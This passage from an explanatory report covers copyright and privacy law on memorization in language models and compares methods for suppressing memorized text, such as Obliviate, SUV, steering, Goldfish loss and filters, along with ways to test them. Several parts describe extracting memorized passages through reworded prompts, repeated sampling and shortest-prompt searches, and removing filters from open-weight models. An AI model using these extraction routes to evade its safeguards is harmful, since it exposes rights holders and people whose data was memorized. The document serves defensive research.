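The narrow target's main weakness is that a model can infringe a novel's copyright without reciting any of it. American courts don't always treat the details of a fictional plot as facts. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), an appeals court ruled against the publisher of a quiz book with 643 questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The publisher argued that the questions tested facts, but the court held that these "facts" were protected expression because the show's writers had invented them. A chatbot that answers hundreds of questions about a novel is in a different position from a book on sale, but the ruling shows that claiming a model retains only facts is an unsafe defense when the work is fiction.

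The closest ruling about a chatbot came on October 27, 2025, in the suit that George R. R. Martin, John Grisham and other authors brought against OpenAI. Judge Sidney Stein in New York refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their books. One example was a summary of Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, which Stein thought an observer could easily find substantially similar to the novel because it conveyed the plot, characters and themes. Lemley and Cooper cite the decision as one of several that have let claims about outputs go forward. Stein found only that the claim was plausible enough to proceed, and did not decide whether the summary infringed or whether fair use would excuse it.

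The EU is moving in a comparable direction for news. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over answers that the Gemini chatbot wrote using retrieved press articles, and the case reached the Court of Justice. In a non-binding opinion to the court on November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar concluded that such answers can infringe press publishers' rights in some circumstances. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the facts in an article remain free to use, but an answer can infringe if it lets readers skip the article. The case concerns a special right for press publishers and text that the chatbot fetched from the web, so it has limited bearing on a novel held in a model's weights.

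Bogen and colleagues think a developer could not rebut a claim about plot or character by retraining the model without the novel and showing that it still described Dumbledore in the same way. That result would seem to show that the novel did not cause the output, and American law excuses someone who independently creates a similar work. However, the fan fiction and wikis left in the data carry over Rowling's expression, so the new model would still have learned the character from her indirectly. Chance differences between training runs also make the comparison unreliable.

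These cases weaken the claim that stopping recitation is enough for copyright, but they do not show that the developer must erase the plot. A model needs the same knowledge to write a 600-word retelling, which might infringe, as it does to write a two-sentence answer or a hostile review, which almost certainly would not. A developer worried about Stein's ruling could train the model to avoid long, detailed retellings of novels under copyright without removing its knowledge of their plots. That would be broader than verbatim unlearning but much narrower than concept unlearning, though someone would still have to decide how much detail is too much.

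### Does the model itself contain a copy?

A model's weights could also be an infringing copy, even before the model writes anything. Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is fixed, and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. The work must be stable enough to last for more than a "transitory duration". A novel saved as a computer file meets this definition. The Copyright Office concluded in its 2025 report that weights containing memorized works meet it too, though Lemley and Cooper note that the report cited no case law.

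They argue that whether a model contains a copy of a book, in the legal sense, depends on the model and the book. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces the first Harry Potter novel every time under a fixed method of choosing tokens, so a court would probably say that it contains a copy, or at least near-perfect instructions for making one. They could not get the model to reproduce *Sandman Slim*, so they think it contains no copy of that book in the legal sense.

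The difficult cases lie in between. Suppose a model continues a prompt with the memorized passage with probability *p* each time. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing the passage, someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. This leaves open whether the passage was in the model all along or the model creates it on the successful attempt.

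Lemley and Cooper give reasons on both sides. The other 999 attempts produce texts that nobody would describe as stored in the model. If every possible output counted as stored, a model that fits in a single data center would contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Microsoft Word can also produce any novel, yet nobody thinks it contains them all. On the other hand, the memorized passage might have a probability of one in a thousand when each alternative has a probability of one in a hundred million. Another 1,000 attempts would probably produce 999 new texts and the same passage again. If it is the most probable continuation, a program that searches for likely sequences may even find it every time.

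They tentatively conclude that text that takes thousands of attempts to extract is probably not a copy in the legal sense, even though a computer scientist would call it memorized. They expect courts to find a copy only where extraction takes relatively little effort. On policy grounds, they would prefer to exempt the weights from copyright and judge the outputs, but they doubt that current law allows this.

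GEMA, a German organization that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favor. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the judges found two versions of GPT-4 contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this memorization was itself a reproduction under copyright law. According to Scharrenberg and Sun, it made no difference to the judges that the model stored the lyrics as probabilities. The judges also held OpenAI responsible, not the users who asked for the lyrics. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) adds that the court dismissed a separate claim about altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the songwriters.

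The ruling is not final because OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. In *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, Preiss and Hersey (2025) describe the status of the model as a likely focus of the appeal. Some lawyers agree with OpenAI. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" to cover an incidental effect of training. A week before the Munich ruling, an English court reached the opposite result, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The two cases involved different models, media and evidence, so the rulings conflict less directly than the headlines suggested.

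On July 31, 2026 the same Munich court went further in GEMA's case against Suno, an AI music generator. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* (2026) reports that the court ruled for GEMA on the basis of six musical works, which the model reproduced in response to relatively simple prompts. EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of data, but the court held that this exception does not cover memorization. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026), the order forbids Suno to store the works "as parameters or other data structures inside the model" and to offer that model in Germany. This judgment is not final either, and Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that the OpenAI appeal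 was still pending when the court ruled against Suno.

The Court of Justice could settle the matter for the whole EU, but it may not do so in *Like Company*. Two of the Hungarian court's four questions concerned training. The press release on the Advocate General's opinion, CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports that Szpunar advised the judges not to answer those two because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) nevertheless discusses training at length and includes a part on the trained model itself. The Court of Justice has yet to rule.

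If the weights are an infringing copy, suppression may not be enough, because neither an output filter nor fine-tuning reliably removes the stored text. The copy would infringe even if the model never output any of that text, and duplicating the model would infringe again. Lemley and Cooper point out that this would affect open-weight models most, since their developers let anyone download the weights. US courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles.

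If courts ask how easily someone can extract the work, as Lemley and Cooper expect, the law may treat the copy as removed once a developer makes extraction hard enough. That protection would be uncertain, because a better extraction method could later reveal a copy in a model that had seemed free of one. A developer might also argue that guardrails make a copy inaccessible and therefore too trivial to count, but Lemley and Cooper concede that this would extend existing law, and they cite research showing that such arguments usually fail. A court could still find that the stored copy is fair use.

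None of this helps much with an order that forbids storage in the parameters. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court recognized how hard it is to remove training data from a finished model, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm suggests filters, licenses or retraining. Filters would deal with the outputs, but only a license or a model without the memorized lyrics would clearly resolve the storage problem. Even this strict approach concerns the wording of particular works, so it doesn't support a demand that the model forget what the songs are about or lose the ability to write German pop.

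### Personal data

Privacy law protects information whatever its wording. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. Suppose a training document states that Carlos has diabetes. If a model can no longer quote the document but still says that Carlos takes insulin, verbatim unlearning has done almost nothing to protect his privacy.

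Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have companies delete their personal data, with exceptions such as the public interest. Researchers often assume that this right extends to trained models, but Bogen and colleagues point out that lawyers still debate this. Data-protection authorities have also disagreed about whether models contain copies of personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's authority argued that language models do not store such data. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected this as a general rule. In its view, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant.

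What the developer should remove depends on Carlos's complaint. If he objects that the developer used his medical record without permission, deleting the record and retraining would meet the objection, even if the new model could still guess his condition. If he fears disclosure, retraining may not help. Bogen and colleagues describe a case where a developer has deleted someone's data, but the model has learned about many similar people. When a user supplies that person's address and other public details, the model infers a health condition. A wrong guess can also do harm. California regulators treat such inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone.

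Suppression has better legal support against privacy claims than against a claim that the weights are a copy. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from its search results in EU countries, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Regulators might likewise accept reasonable efforts to keep a chatbot from disclosing someone's details, and test those efforts by trying to extract the details. However, a filter that blocks facts about a person may need a stored list of those facts. Retraining is hardly practical for every request, because California gives businesses only 45 days to respond, extendable to 90.

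Privacy requires removing a set of facts about a person. This set is broader than any single document but usually narrower than everything about the person, because erasing everything would often remove too much. For example, a model stripped of all information about Rowling could not identify her as the author of *Harry Potter*.

### Hazardous knowledge

For dangerous knowledge, wording hardly matters, because a method for making a toxic chemical is as useful in paraphrase as in the paper that first described it. The safety target is almost the reverse of copyright's, since copyright does not protect procedures, processes and methods under section 102(b), and those are what a developer would want the model to forget.

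An international scientific report for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul suggested that unlearning could help remove capabilities useful for explosives, biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. Bogen and colleagues accept that developers can take some obviously dangerous items out of training data, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. Most hazardous knowledge is harder to isolate. A model can work out formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, and removing the course would make the model useless to students.

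A user can also supply the missing knowledge by pasting a chemical recipe into the prompt, and a model that has forgotten the recipe may still explain its difficult steps. It may also provide one harmless-looking detail that the user lacks, such as the conditions for a single reaction. The danger depends on what the user already knows and intends to do, and drug-discovery systems are meant to make some of the same expertise easier to obtain. A safety team therefore has to test how much a model helps someone with a dangerous task, which can't be measured by comparing the model's output with the original text.

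## Suppressing a work's wording in a trained model

A developer can stop a trained model from reciting a long passage by making some of the passage's tokens unlikely, because recitation requires every token to be correct. The developer doesn't have to find where the weights store the work. Obliviate, Microsoft's method for stopping a model from reciting the Harry Potter books, works this way. Other methods act on whole passages, on the model's internal computation while it writes, or on the original training.

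### Obliviate, step by step

The developer marks the tokens to change in the text to be suppressed. The *stride* is the number of tokens left alone between two marked ones, so a stride of 5 marks every sixth token. Russinovich and Salem used a stride of 5 for their main tests.

At each marked position the original model has a ranked list of candidates for the next token, and in a memorized passage the true next token is at the top. The method takes the ten most probable candidates, drops the memorized one and scales up the other nine until their probabilities again add up to 1. If *p*(*x*) is the original probability of candidate *x*, and *m* is the memorized token, the new target for each of the nine is

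$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{y \in \text{top 10},\; y \neq m} p(y)}$$

Suppose the memorized word had a probability of 95%, the runner-up had 2%, and the other eight candidates shared another 2%. Without the memorized word, the remaining nine add up to 4%, so the runner-up's target probability becomes 50%. The replacements tend to fit the sentence because they come from the model's own list.

Fine-tuning then moves the model's predictions at the marked positions toward this target. The *forget loss* measures how far away they still are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The *maintain loss* applies the same measure to all the other tokens, but there the target is the original model's own predictions. Ordinary training on those tokens would be a simpler way to keep the model fluent, but it would also teach the model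 five-sixths of the passage all over again. Fine-tuning minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses,

$$\text{total loss} = a \times \text{forget loss} + b \times \text{maintain loss}$$

and the developer chooses the multipliers *a* and *b*. Training stops once the probability of the memorized tokens has fallen below a set threshold.

The model's general performance dropped sharply when Russinovich and Salem left out the maintain loss. Other choices made little difference, such as whether the list held 5, 10 or 20 candidates, or whether replacements had to match the capitalization of the original word.

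The method skips marked tokens that are special tokens for the start or end of a text, and those to which the model gives a probability of 100%. When a token has a probability of 100%, every alternative has a probability of about zero, so their ranking is arbitrary, and training toward it could push the model in a random direction.

### Why a few tokens are enough

If a model gives every token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, the probability that it produces the whole passage is

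$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

A stride of 5 marks eight of the 50 tokens. Suppose that fine-tuning cuts each of those eight to 0.1 and leaves the other 42 at 0.99. The probability becomes

$$0.99^{42} \times 0.1^{8} \approx 6.6 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about 7 in a billion. A model that recited the passage three times in five now recites it about once in 150 million tries. That is far below the 0.1% at which Cooper and colleagues, in their study of 200 books, counted a run of tokens as memorized.

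Skipped tokens weaken the effect. If the model had given six of the eight marked tokens a probability of 100%, only two would change, and the passage would still have a probability of about 0.7%. The best-memorized passages are the most likely to contain such tokens.

The calculation also covers only exact copies. If a changed word didn't affect the model's later predictions, the model would still produce the other 42 tokens about 66% of the time, giving the same passage with up to eight words altered. A changed word often changes what the model writes next, but in the Privet Drive experiment described earlier, the model continued Rowling's sentence even after the researchers had altered the prompt.

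### What the tests found

Russinovich and Salem tested four models with 6 to 8 billion weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's instruction-tuned version of it, Qwen 2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 6B. They first fine-tuned each model on ten invented articles of about 380 words each until it could reproduce them almost perfectly. They also used excerpts from ten literary works that were in the models' original training data. Nine are classics that are out of copyright, such as *Moby Dick* and *Frankenstein*, and the tenth is the first Harry Potter novel, which is still in copyright.

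For each text, they tried prompts of 8 to 20 tokens from several starting points. They generated text both by always choosing the most probable token and by allowing some randomness, then kept the longest match with the original. On the invented articles, this fell from more than 360 words to 4 or 5. On the literary excerpts, it ended at 2 to 5 words, well under the eleven-word extract that the EU's Court of Justice has said copyright can protect.

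The stride seems to control how long a match can get. At a stride of 50, which changes about 2% of the tokens, the longest match was 68 tokens, not much more than the distance between two changed tokens. The model apparently recites until it meets a changed token and then stops following the text. Strides of 5 or less gave nearly the same result. At a stride of 0, which changes every token, the model began to repeat words and lost 7% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

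General ability mostly stayed the same at the standard setting. Russinovich and Salem report that no benchmark score fell by more than 1%, but their tables contain two exceptions. On Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, Qwen lost 2.1 points after the treatment for the invented articles and 1.8 points after the one for the literary articles. None of the other 30 comparisons shows a drop of more than half a point, and several scores rose by about a point, so some of these changes are probably noise.

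The overlap figures are hard to interpret. Russinovich and Salem call their measure the longest common *subsequence*, which normally allows gaps. But two unrelated 380-word articles would share dozens of words in the same order, so a result of 4 or 5 presumably refers to unbroken runs. A copy with every sixth word changed would also have runs of five words, and it would differ from the original in about 63 of 380 words, which is consistent with the "over 60" word edits reported after treatment. However, the overlap in word pairs also fell steeply, and the sample output that Russinovich and Salem print soon departs from the novel, which suggests that the outputs were not such copies. In the sample, the Dursleys are proud of a son called Donald, and there is trouble over a broken window.

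The boy's name in the book is Dudley. One wrong name proves little, since a model that is free to continue a story may invent anything, but it suggests that the method may suppress facts from the books as well as their wording. The stride marks tokens by counting, regardless of meaning, so some of them will be names, dates and places. Russinovich and Salem did not test whether a treated model still knows the books, and their four benchmarks would not detect this loss because they measure general knowledge and reasoning.

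The experiment was also small. Its ten articles contain roughly 5,000 tokens, and a stride of 5 marks about 830 of them. An 80,000-word novel would have more than 17,000 marked tokens, and a developer with many removal requests would have to treat hundreds of novels.

Russinovich and Salem designed the method for ordinary use and do not claim that it withstands a determined attacker, who could still extract information with a series of yes-or-no questions. They ran one adversarial test, on the first five sentences of the Harry Potter novel. A program searched for the shortest prompt that would make the model output each sentence. A sentence counted as memorized only if that prompt was shorter than the sentence itself. After treatment, the sentences no longer counted as memorized and scored about the same as reworded versions that the models had never seen.

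Suppression may also make it harder for an author to show that their novel was in the training data. Russinovich and Salem point out that most ways of proving this depend on getting the model to recite the text.

### Suppressing passages from 500 books

Obliviate starts with a given list of passages. *SUV* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first searches for the passages that need treatment, which makes it practical for a much larger collection. Xu and colleagues assembled 500 well-known books, most of them in copyright, and worked with Llama 3.1 8B.

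A program moves a window along each book, prompts the model with a short stretch and compares its continuation with the real one. If the two are similar enough, the passage goes on the list. This takes a few minutes per book. The method then has the model continue the same prompt in a different genre, which produces a fluent alternative unlike the original.

The fine-tuning uses Direct Preference Optimization, which developers also use to shape the tone and behavior of chatbots. Each training example contains a prompt, a continuation to favor (here, the genre-shifted text) and a continuation to avoid (the book's own text). Training raises the probability of the favored continuation relative to the other.

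Two safeguards protect the model's other abilities. The first deals with conflicts between unlearning and everything else. A gradient is the direction in which a training step moves the weights. Let $g_p$ be the gradient for unlearning and $g_u$ the gradient that preserves performance on unrelated text. When they point in opposing directions, the method removes the opposing part of $g_p$:

$$\tilde{g}_p = g_p - \frac{\langle g_u, g_p \rangle}{\lVert g_u \rVert^2}\, g_u$$

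The second safeguard estimates how much each weight matters for the memorized passages and for unrelated text, and penalizes large changes to weights that matter mainly for unrelated text. Xu and colleagues built one version that applies both safeguards in a single round of training and another that trains with each separately and adds the resulting weight changes together.

They scored overlap with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Treatment with the second version reduced the number of chunks of the 500 books that scored above 0.5 from 1,264 to 23, and the number above 0.7 from 751 to 6. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 65.4% to 64.6%, whereas training without either safeguard cut it to 54.9%.

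However, some failures don't show in the average. The worst chunk still scored 0.86 with the second version and 0.98 with the first, so at least one passage survived almost intact. Rights holders will care about this worst case, because one recited page is enough for a claim. The search may also have missed some passages, since it relies on randomly sampled continuations, which can differ from the book by chance.

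SUV gives better results than cruder methods. Xu and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set, and NPO, a related method that later work on erasing knowledge uses heavily. The model treated with gradient ascent produced a row of commas when prompted with the start of the Dursley sentence, and the NPO model produced a jumble of words. The model treated with SUV called the Dursleys "perfectly normal, boring people" who had made money from the wizarding world, which is readable and original but wrong about the plot. Like Russinovich and Salem, Xu and colleagues tested general ability but asked no questions about the books.

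The method assumes that a model has memorized only a few passages in each book. This is reasonable for Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. For that model, the list of passages would cover nearly the whole text, so the method could leave out much less of the book.

### Does a model rebuild what it recites?

Both methods rest on the assumption that a developer can change recitation without much effect on the rest of the model. Huang, Yang and Potts, the researchers behind the Stanford AI Lab account of the Dursley sentence, gave reasons to doubt this in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). A common hypothesis at the time was that memorized text depends on particular weights or mechanisms, which a developer could find and switch off. They argued instead that a model partly rebuilds the text from its general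 language ability.

In one experiment, researchers continued training two copies of a saved model from Pythia, a family of small research models. They trained both copies on the same data, but also trained one repeatedly on a set of planted passages. The copy trained without the passages could still correctly predict about a quarter of the tokens in the text the other copy had memorized.

For the remaining tokens, they transplanted internal states from the copy that had memorized the passages into the one that had not. A transplant could make the second copy produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never as many as four. No single internal state contained a whole passage. In most layers, more than half of the successful transplants still worked when the second copy computed that layer with its own weights, which it had learned from other text. A few early layers differed more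 between the copies and probably held some of the memorized information.

Huang and colleagues then tested existing unlearning methods on GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million weights, training it to stop continuing a set of memorized passages. With the original prompts, two of the methods left 22% of the passages fully recoverable. The share rose to 56% when the researchers tried about a thousand altered prompts for each passage, some starting or ending at a different point and some with a word replaced by a similar one. In one example, a model no longer continued a Shakespeare sonnet from its opening lines, but completed it correctly when the prompt included a few more lines. A third method, which switched off selected neurons, worked better, but the model often repeated itself.

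These models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The argument about mechanism holds up better, and it has different implications for removal and suppression. It is a serious obstacle to removal, because if a model uses the same machinery to recite a passage and to write ordinary English, a developer cannot cut out the passage and leave the rest untouched.

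Suppressing a work's wording requires less change to a model than unlearning a concept, because the output stops matching the text as soon as a few tokens change and ordinary predictions can be left alone. The small benchmark losses of Obliviate and SUV suggest that this is possible without much damage. Obliviate's maintain loss deliberately preserves the model's predictions for five out of six tokens, including the memorized ones. Someone who typed in the right word at each marked position could probably get the next five tokens from the model. The method leaves most of the stored passage in place, so calling it removal would be inaccurate.

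The finding does expose a weakness in suppression, though. Many different prompts can lead a model to reproduce the same memorized passage, so training on a few of them may not stop the others from working. Obliviate changes predictions throughout the text, which should help when a prompt starts in the middle. But apart from the test on five sentences, Russinovich and Salem used only exact extracts as prompts, so their results may not hold for reworded ones.

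### Steering while the model writes

A developer can interfere with the model's computation each time it writes, instead of changing its weights. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) describes a method that acts on the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer computes for each token. The method tries to intervene only where the model is drawing on a memorized text.

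To find those places, Zhang and colleagues compare the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the text, such as an earlier saved version. For each token $x_t$ they compute

$$\omega_t = \log p_{\text{model}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In a sentence that gives Alice's phone number, both models assign a high probability to the word "is" after "phone number", so the difference between them there is near zero. Only a model that has memorized the number assigns a high probability to its digits, so the difference there is large. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the tenth of positions with the largest differences accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total positive difference. This fits with Huang and colleagues' finding that much of a recitation is ordinary language, while a smaller number of tokens carry what is specific to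 the text. Obliviate's fixed stride does not distinguish between these two kinds of token.

The reference model is needed only for the preparation, which produces two directions in the space of hidden states. The first, *u*, detects a state typical of memorized text. The second, *v*, is the direction of the correction. While the model writes, software computes how strongly the hidden state *h* lines up with *u*, and if the result exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, it adjusts the state:

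$$h' = h - \beta\,(u^{\top}h)\,v \qquad \text{if } |u^{\top}h| > \epsilon$$

The strength $\beta$ is adjustable. The tests on Pythia used a variant that corrects only for the amount above the threshold.

Steering reduced exact recitation in the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model from 89% of the test passages to 7%, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by about half. In the 2.8-billion-weight model, recitation fell from 53% to 7% and perplexity rose by 30%.

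A separate test on the smaller model measured what replaced the exact copies. At a low steering strength, exact copies of the original fell from 53.5% of outputs to 24.8%. But close paraphrases, which a program rated as very similar in meaning to the original without being exact copies, rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some exact copies had evidently become paraphrases. Together, the two categories still fell from 84% of outputs to 60%, so the steering did more than turn exact copies into close paraphrases.

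The program could not tell a harmless paraphrase from a copy with one word changed, and copyright law treats those very differently. Many outputs seem to have stayed close to the original wording, since on average 55% of the four-token sequences in the steered outputs still came from the source, compared with 81% before steering. At the highest steering strength, exact copies fell to 0.046 and close paraphrases to 0.198, but the quality of the text probably fell too.

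Text repeated in the training data is particularly hard to suppress. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on invented customer records, then used steering to suppress them. When each record had appeared in three copies, strong steering cut the share that could be extracted in full from 77% to 1%, but the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 61% to 22%. With eight copies, 84% of the records could still be extracted in full after the same treatment. A gentler setting, which acts only after two suspicious tokens in a row, preserved more of the model's ability but suppressed much less, and had no effect with eight copies. A short round of fine-tuning on these records is very different from training on a novel among trillions of other tokens, but a best-seller with many copies online still looks like a hard case for this method.

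### Preventing memorization during training

The Stanford researchers concluded that developers should also act earlier, for example by removing duplicates from the training data or by changing what the model learns from each text. The *Goldfish loss*, which inspired Obliviate, takes the second route. During training the model reads every token, but a small share of them do not count when the weights change:

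$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $G_i$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens not skipped. A hash function, which turns any input into a fixed number, determines whether to skip a token based on the tokens just before it. The same tokens are therefore skipped in every identical copy of a passage, and the model is never trained to predict them there, however often the passage appears in the training data.

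*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test so far, on two open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens with a Goldfish loss that skips 2% of them. The team planted passages from Project Gutenberg books in the training data, in 1 to 128 copies. They later gave the models up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and asked for the next 500. The average ROUGE-L score was about 0.18 at every number of copies, the same as for passages the models had never seen.

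The team also ruled out repetitive output as the cause of the low overlap. When the models always chose the most probable token, they tended to repeat themselves, and repetitive text scores low on overlap even if the work's wording has not been suppressed. With some randomness in the choice, the text became as varied as real prose and the overlap stayed equally low.

It is less clear how much of this success is due to the Goldfish loss. With a gap every 50 tokens or so, the model should still be able to recite the stretches in between, yet the longest unbroken match averaged only about 1% of the 500 tokens, or five to six tokens. The size of the corpus may also have helped. In the planted-text experiments described in the first section, memorization was weaker when the same number of copies sat in a larger corpus, and 128 copies are very few among 15 trillion tokens. Comparison with a 70-billion-weight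 model trained in the same way without the Goldfish loss would settle the question, but the report does not include one.

The method failed on 22 of 10,672 test passages, which scored 0.7 or higher. All 22 came from texts such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution, which appear on the web in many slightly different copies. Hernández-Cano and colleagues explain that one extra line break among the preceding 50 tokens changes the hash, so the gaps fall in different places. The model can then learn from one copy what it missed in another. A popular novel that circulates in many pirated versions would have the same problem.

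A developer can't apply this method to a finished model without retraining it. The method also limits the memorization of every text, including texts that anyone may quote. Its advantage is that it acts before anyone complains. Obliviate and SUV need a copy of each work, and they protect only the works on the list.

### Filters, and who controls the model

The simplest option leaves the model as it is and checks its output. A filter compares each answer with an index of protected texts and blocks or rewrites any passage that matches. Russinovich and Salem report that companies mainly use filters and train models to decline requests for protected text. They give the content filters in Microsoft's Azure cloud service as an example. A filter can cover a new book within minutes and can't damage the model's other abilities. But a filter that looks for exact matches misses near-verbatim copies,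 as Huang and colleagues note, and checking every answer takes extra computation.

| Method | When it acts | Changes the weights? | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate | After training | Yes | The text to suppress | Little testing with reworded prompts, none of knowledge about the books |
| SUV | After training | Yes | The books, to search for memorized passages | A few passages survive almost intact |
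| Steering | While the model writes | No | Memorized examples and a less exposed reference model | Worse predictions on ordinary text |
| Goldfish loss | During the original training | Yes, from the start | No list of works | Slightly different copies fill the gaps |
| Output filter | After the model has written | No | An index of protected texts | Changed wording gets through |

The choice of method depends heavily on who runs the model. A company that offers a chatbot on its own servers can combine several methods, such as by suppressing the most memorized passages in the weights and filtering for the rest. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads the model can run it without the steering or filters. Xu and colleagues argue that only changes to the weights remain when a model is released openly. Further fine-tuning may undo even those changes.

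## Testing whether a work's wording is gone

A developer can test whether a novel's wording has been suppressed by prompting the model and scoring how closely its outputs follow the book. The same model can pass or fail depending on how similarity is scored, how many attempts are made and how long a match must be to count.

### Scoring one sentence

Suppose a novel contains the sentence "The old ferry left the harbor at dawn, and nobody on the quay waved." One model writes a near copy: "The old ferry left the harbor at noon, and nobody on the quay waved." Another writes a paraphrase: "At dawn the ferry sailed, and no one stood waving on the quay." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the common measures give these results:

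| Measure | Near copy | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the whole sentence | No | No |
| Longest unbroken run of shared words | 7 | 3 |
| Longest common subsequence | 13 | 6 |
| Edit distance | 1 | 11 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.93 | 0.44 |

The *longest common subsequence* counts the words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps between them. The near copy has every word of the original except "dawn", so it scores 13 out of 14. The longest unbroken run is much shorter because it stops at the changed word.

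*Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. A simpler version, Hamming distance, compares the texts position by position, so a single added word can make it much larger. If the model had copied the sentence but written "the old grey ferry", every later word would move along by one. There would be 12 mismatches in the first 14 words under Hamming distance, but the Levenshtein distance for the whole sentence would be 1.

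*ROUGE-L* adjusts the longest common subsequence for length. If the subsequence has *L* words and the two texts have *m* and *n*, its usual balanced form is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

For the near copy this is 26/28, or 0.93. Even unrelated texts score above zero, as the unseen passages in the Apertus tests did.

### Many samples instead of one run

Testers often generate a single output per prompt with *greedy decoding*, which always chooses the most probable token. This makes the test repeatable, but it can miss wording that the model can still reproduce. Suppose a sentence in the work has "dawn" after "the harbor at", and the model gives "noon" a probability of 40% at that point, "dawn" 35%, and every other word in the sentence 100%. Greedy decoding will always produce "noon", so it will never reproduce the sentence exactly. Ordinary random sampling will reproduce it in 35%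 of runs, so someone who tries ten times has about a 99% chance of seeing it.

*Leak@k* (2025) reports that most evaluations of unlearning still use greedy decoding. On five datasets, *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that all but one of the random sampling settings it compared leaked more passages than greedy decoding after about 3 to 20 samples per passage.

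A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of exact recitation in a single pass, without sampling. Outsiders testing a commercial chatbot usually have to sample, and finding no recitation is weaker evidence that the wording is gone than it looks. If the model recites a passage with a probability of 0.3% per attempt, 1,000 attempts would still fail to produce it about one time in twenty.

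### Why a match has to be long

Any competent model will sometimes write the same few words as a novelist. A match is evidence of memorization only if it is long enough that the model would be very unlikely to produce it otherwise. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested shorter matches on OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the training cutoff, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued the text exactly. For continuations of 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the unseen ones, so ordinary prediction could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization. For 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.74%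 of the training passages and on one supposedly unseen passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

The prompt can also supply the answer. A chatbot can repeat a sentence on request whether or not it has memorized it, and Cooper and colleagues found that a model repeated training text and unseen text equally often. More serious methods have the same problem, including the shortest-prompt test that Russinovich and Salem ran on Obliviate. Cooper and colleagues used a test of this kind to get Llama 2 13B to produce both a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Russinovich and Salem therefore needed the comparison they made with unseen, reworded sentences.

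The 50-token minimum is a standard of scientific evidence and has no legal force. The eleven-word extract in the EU ruling mentioned earlier would be only about 15 tokens. A developer may therefore want to look for shorter matches too, but will need to know how many would occur by chance.

### A dispute over five-word matches

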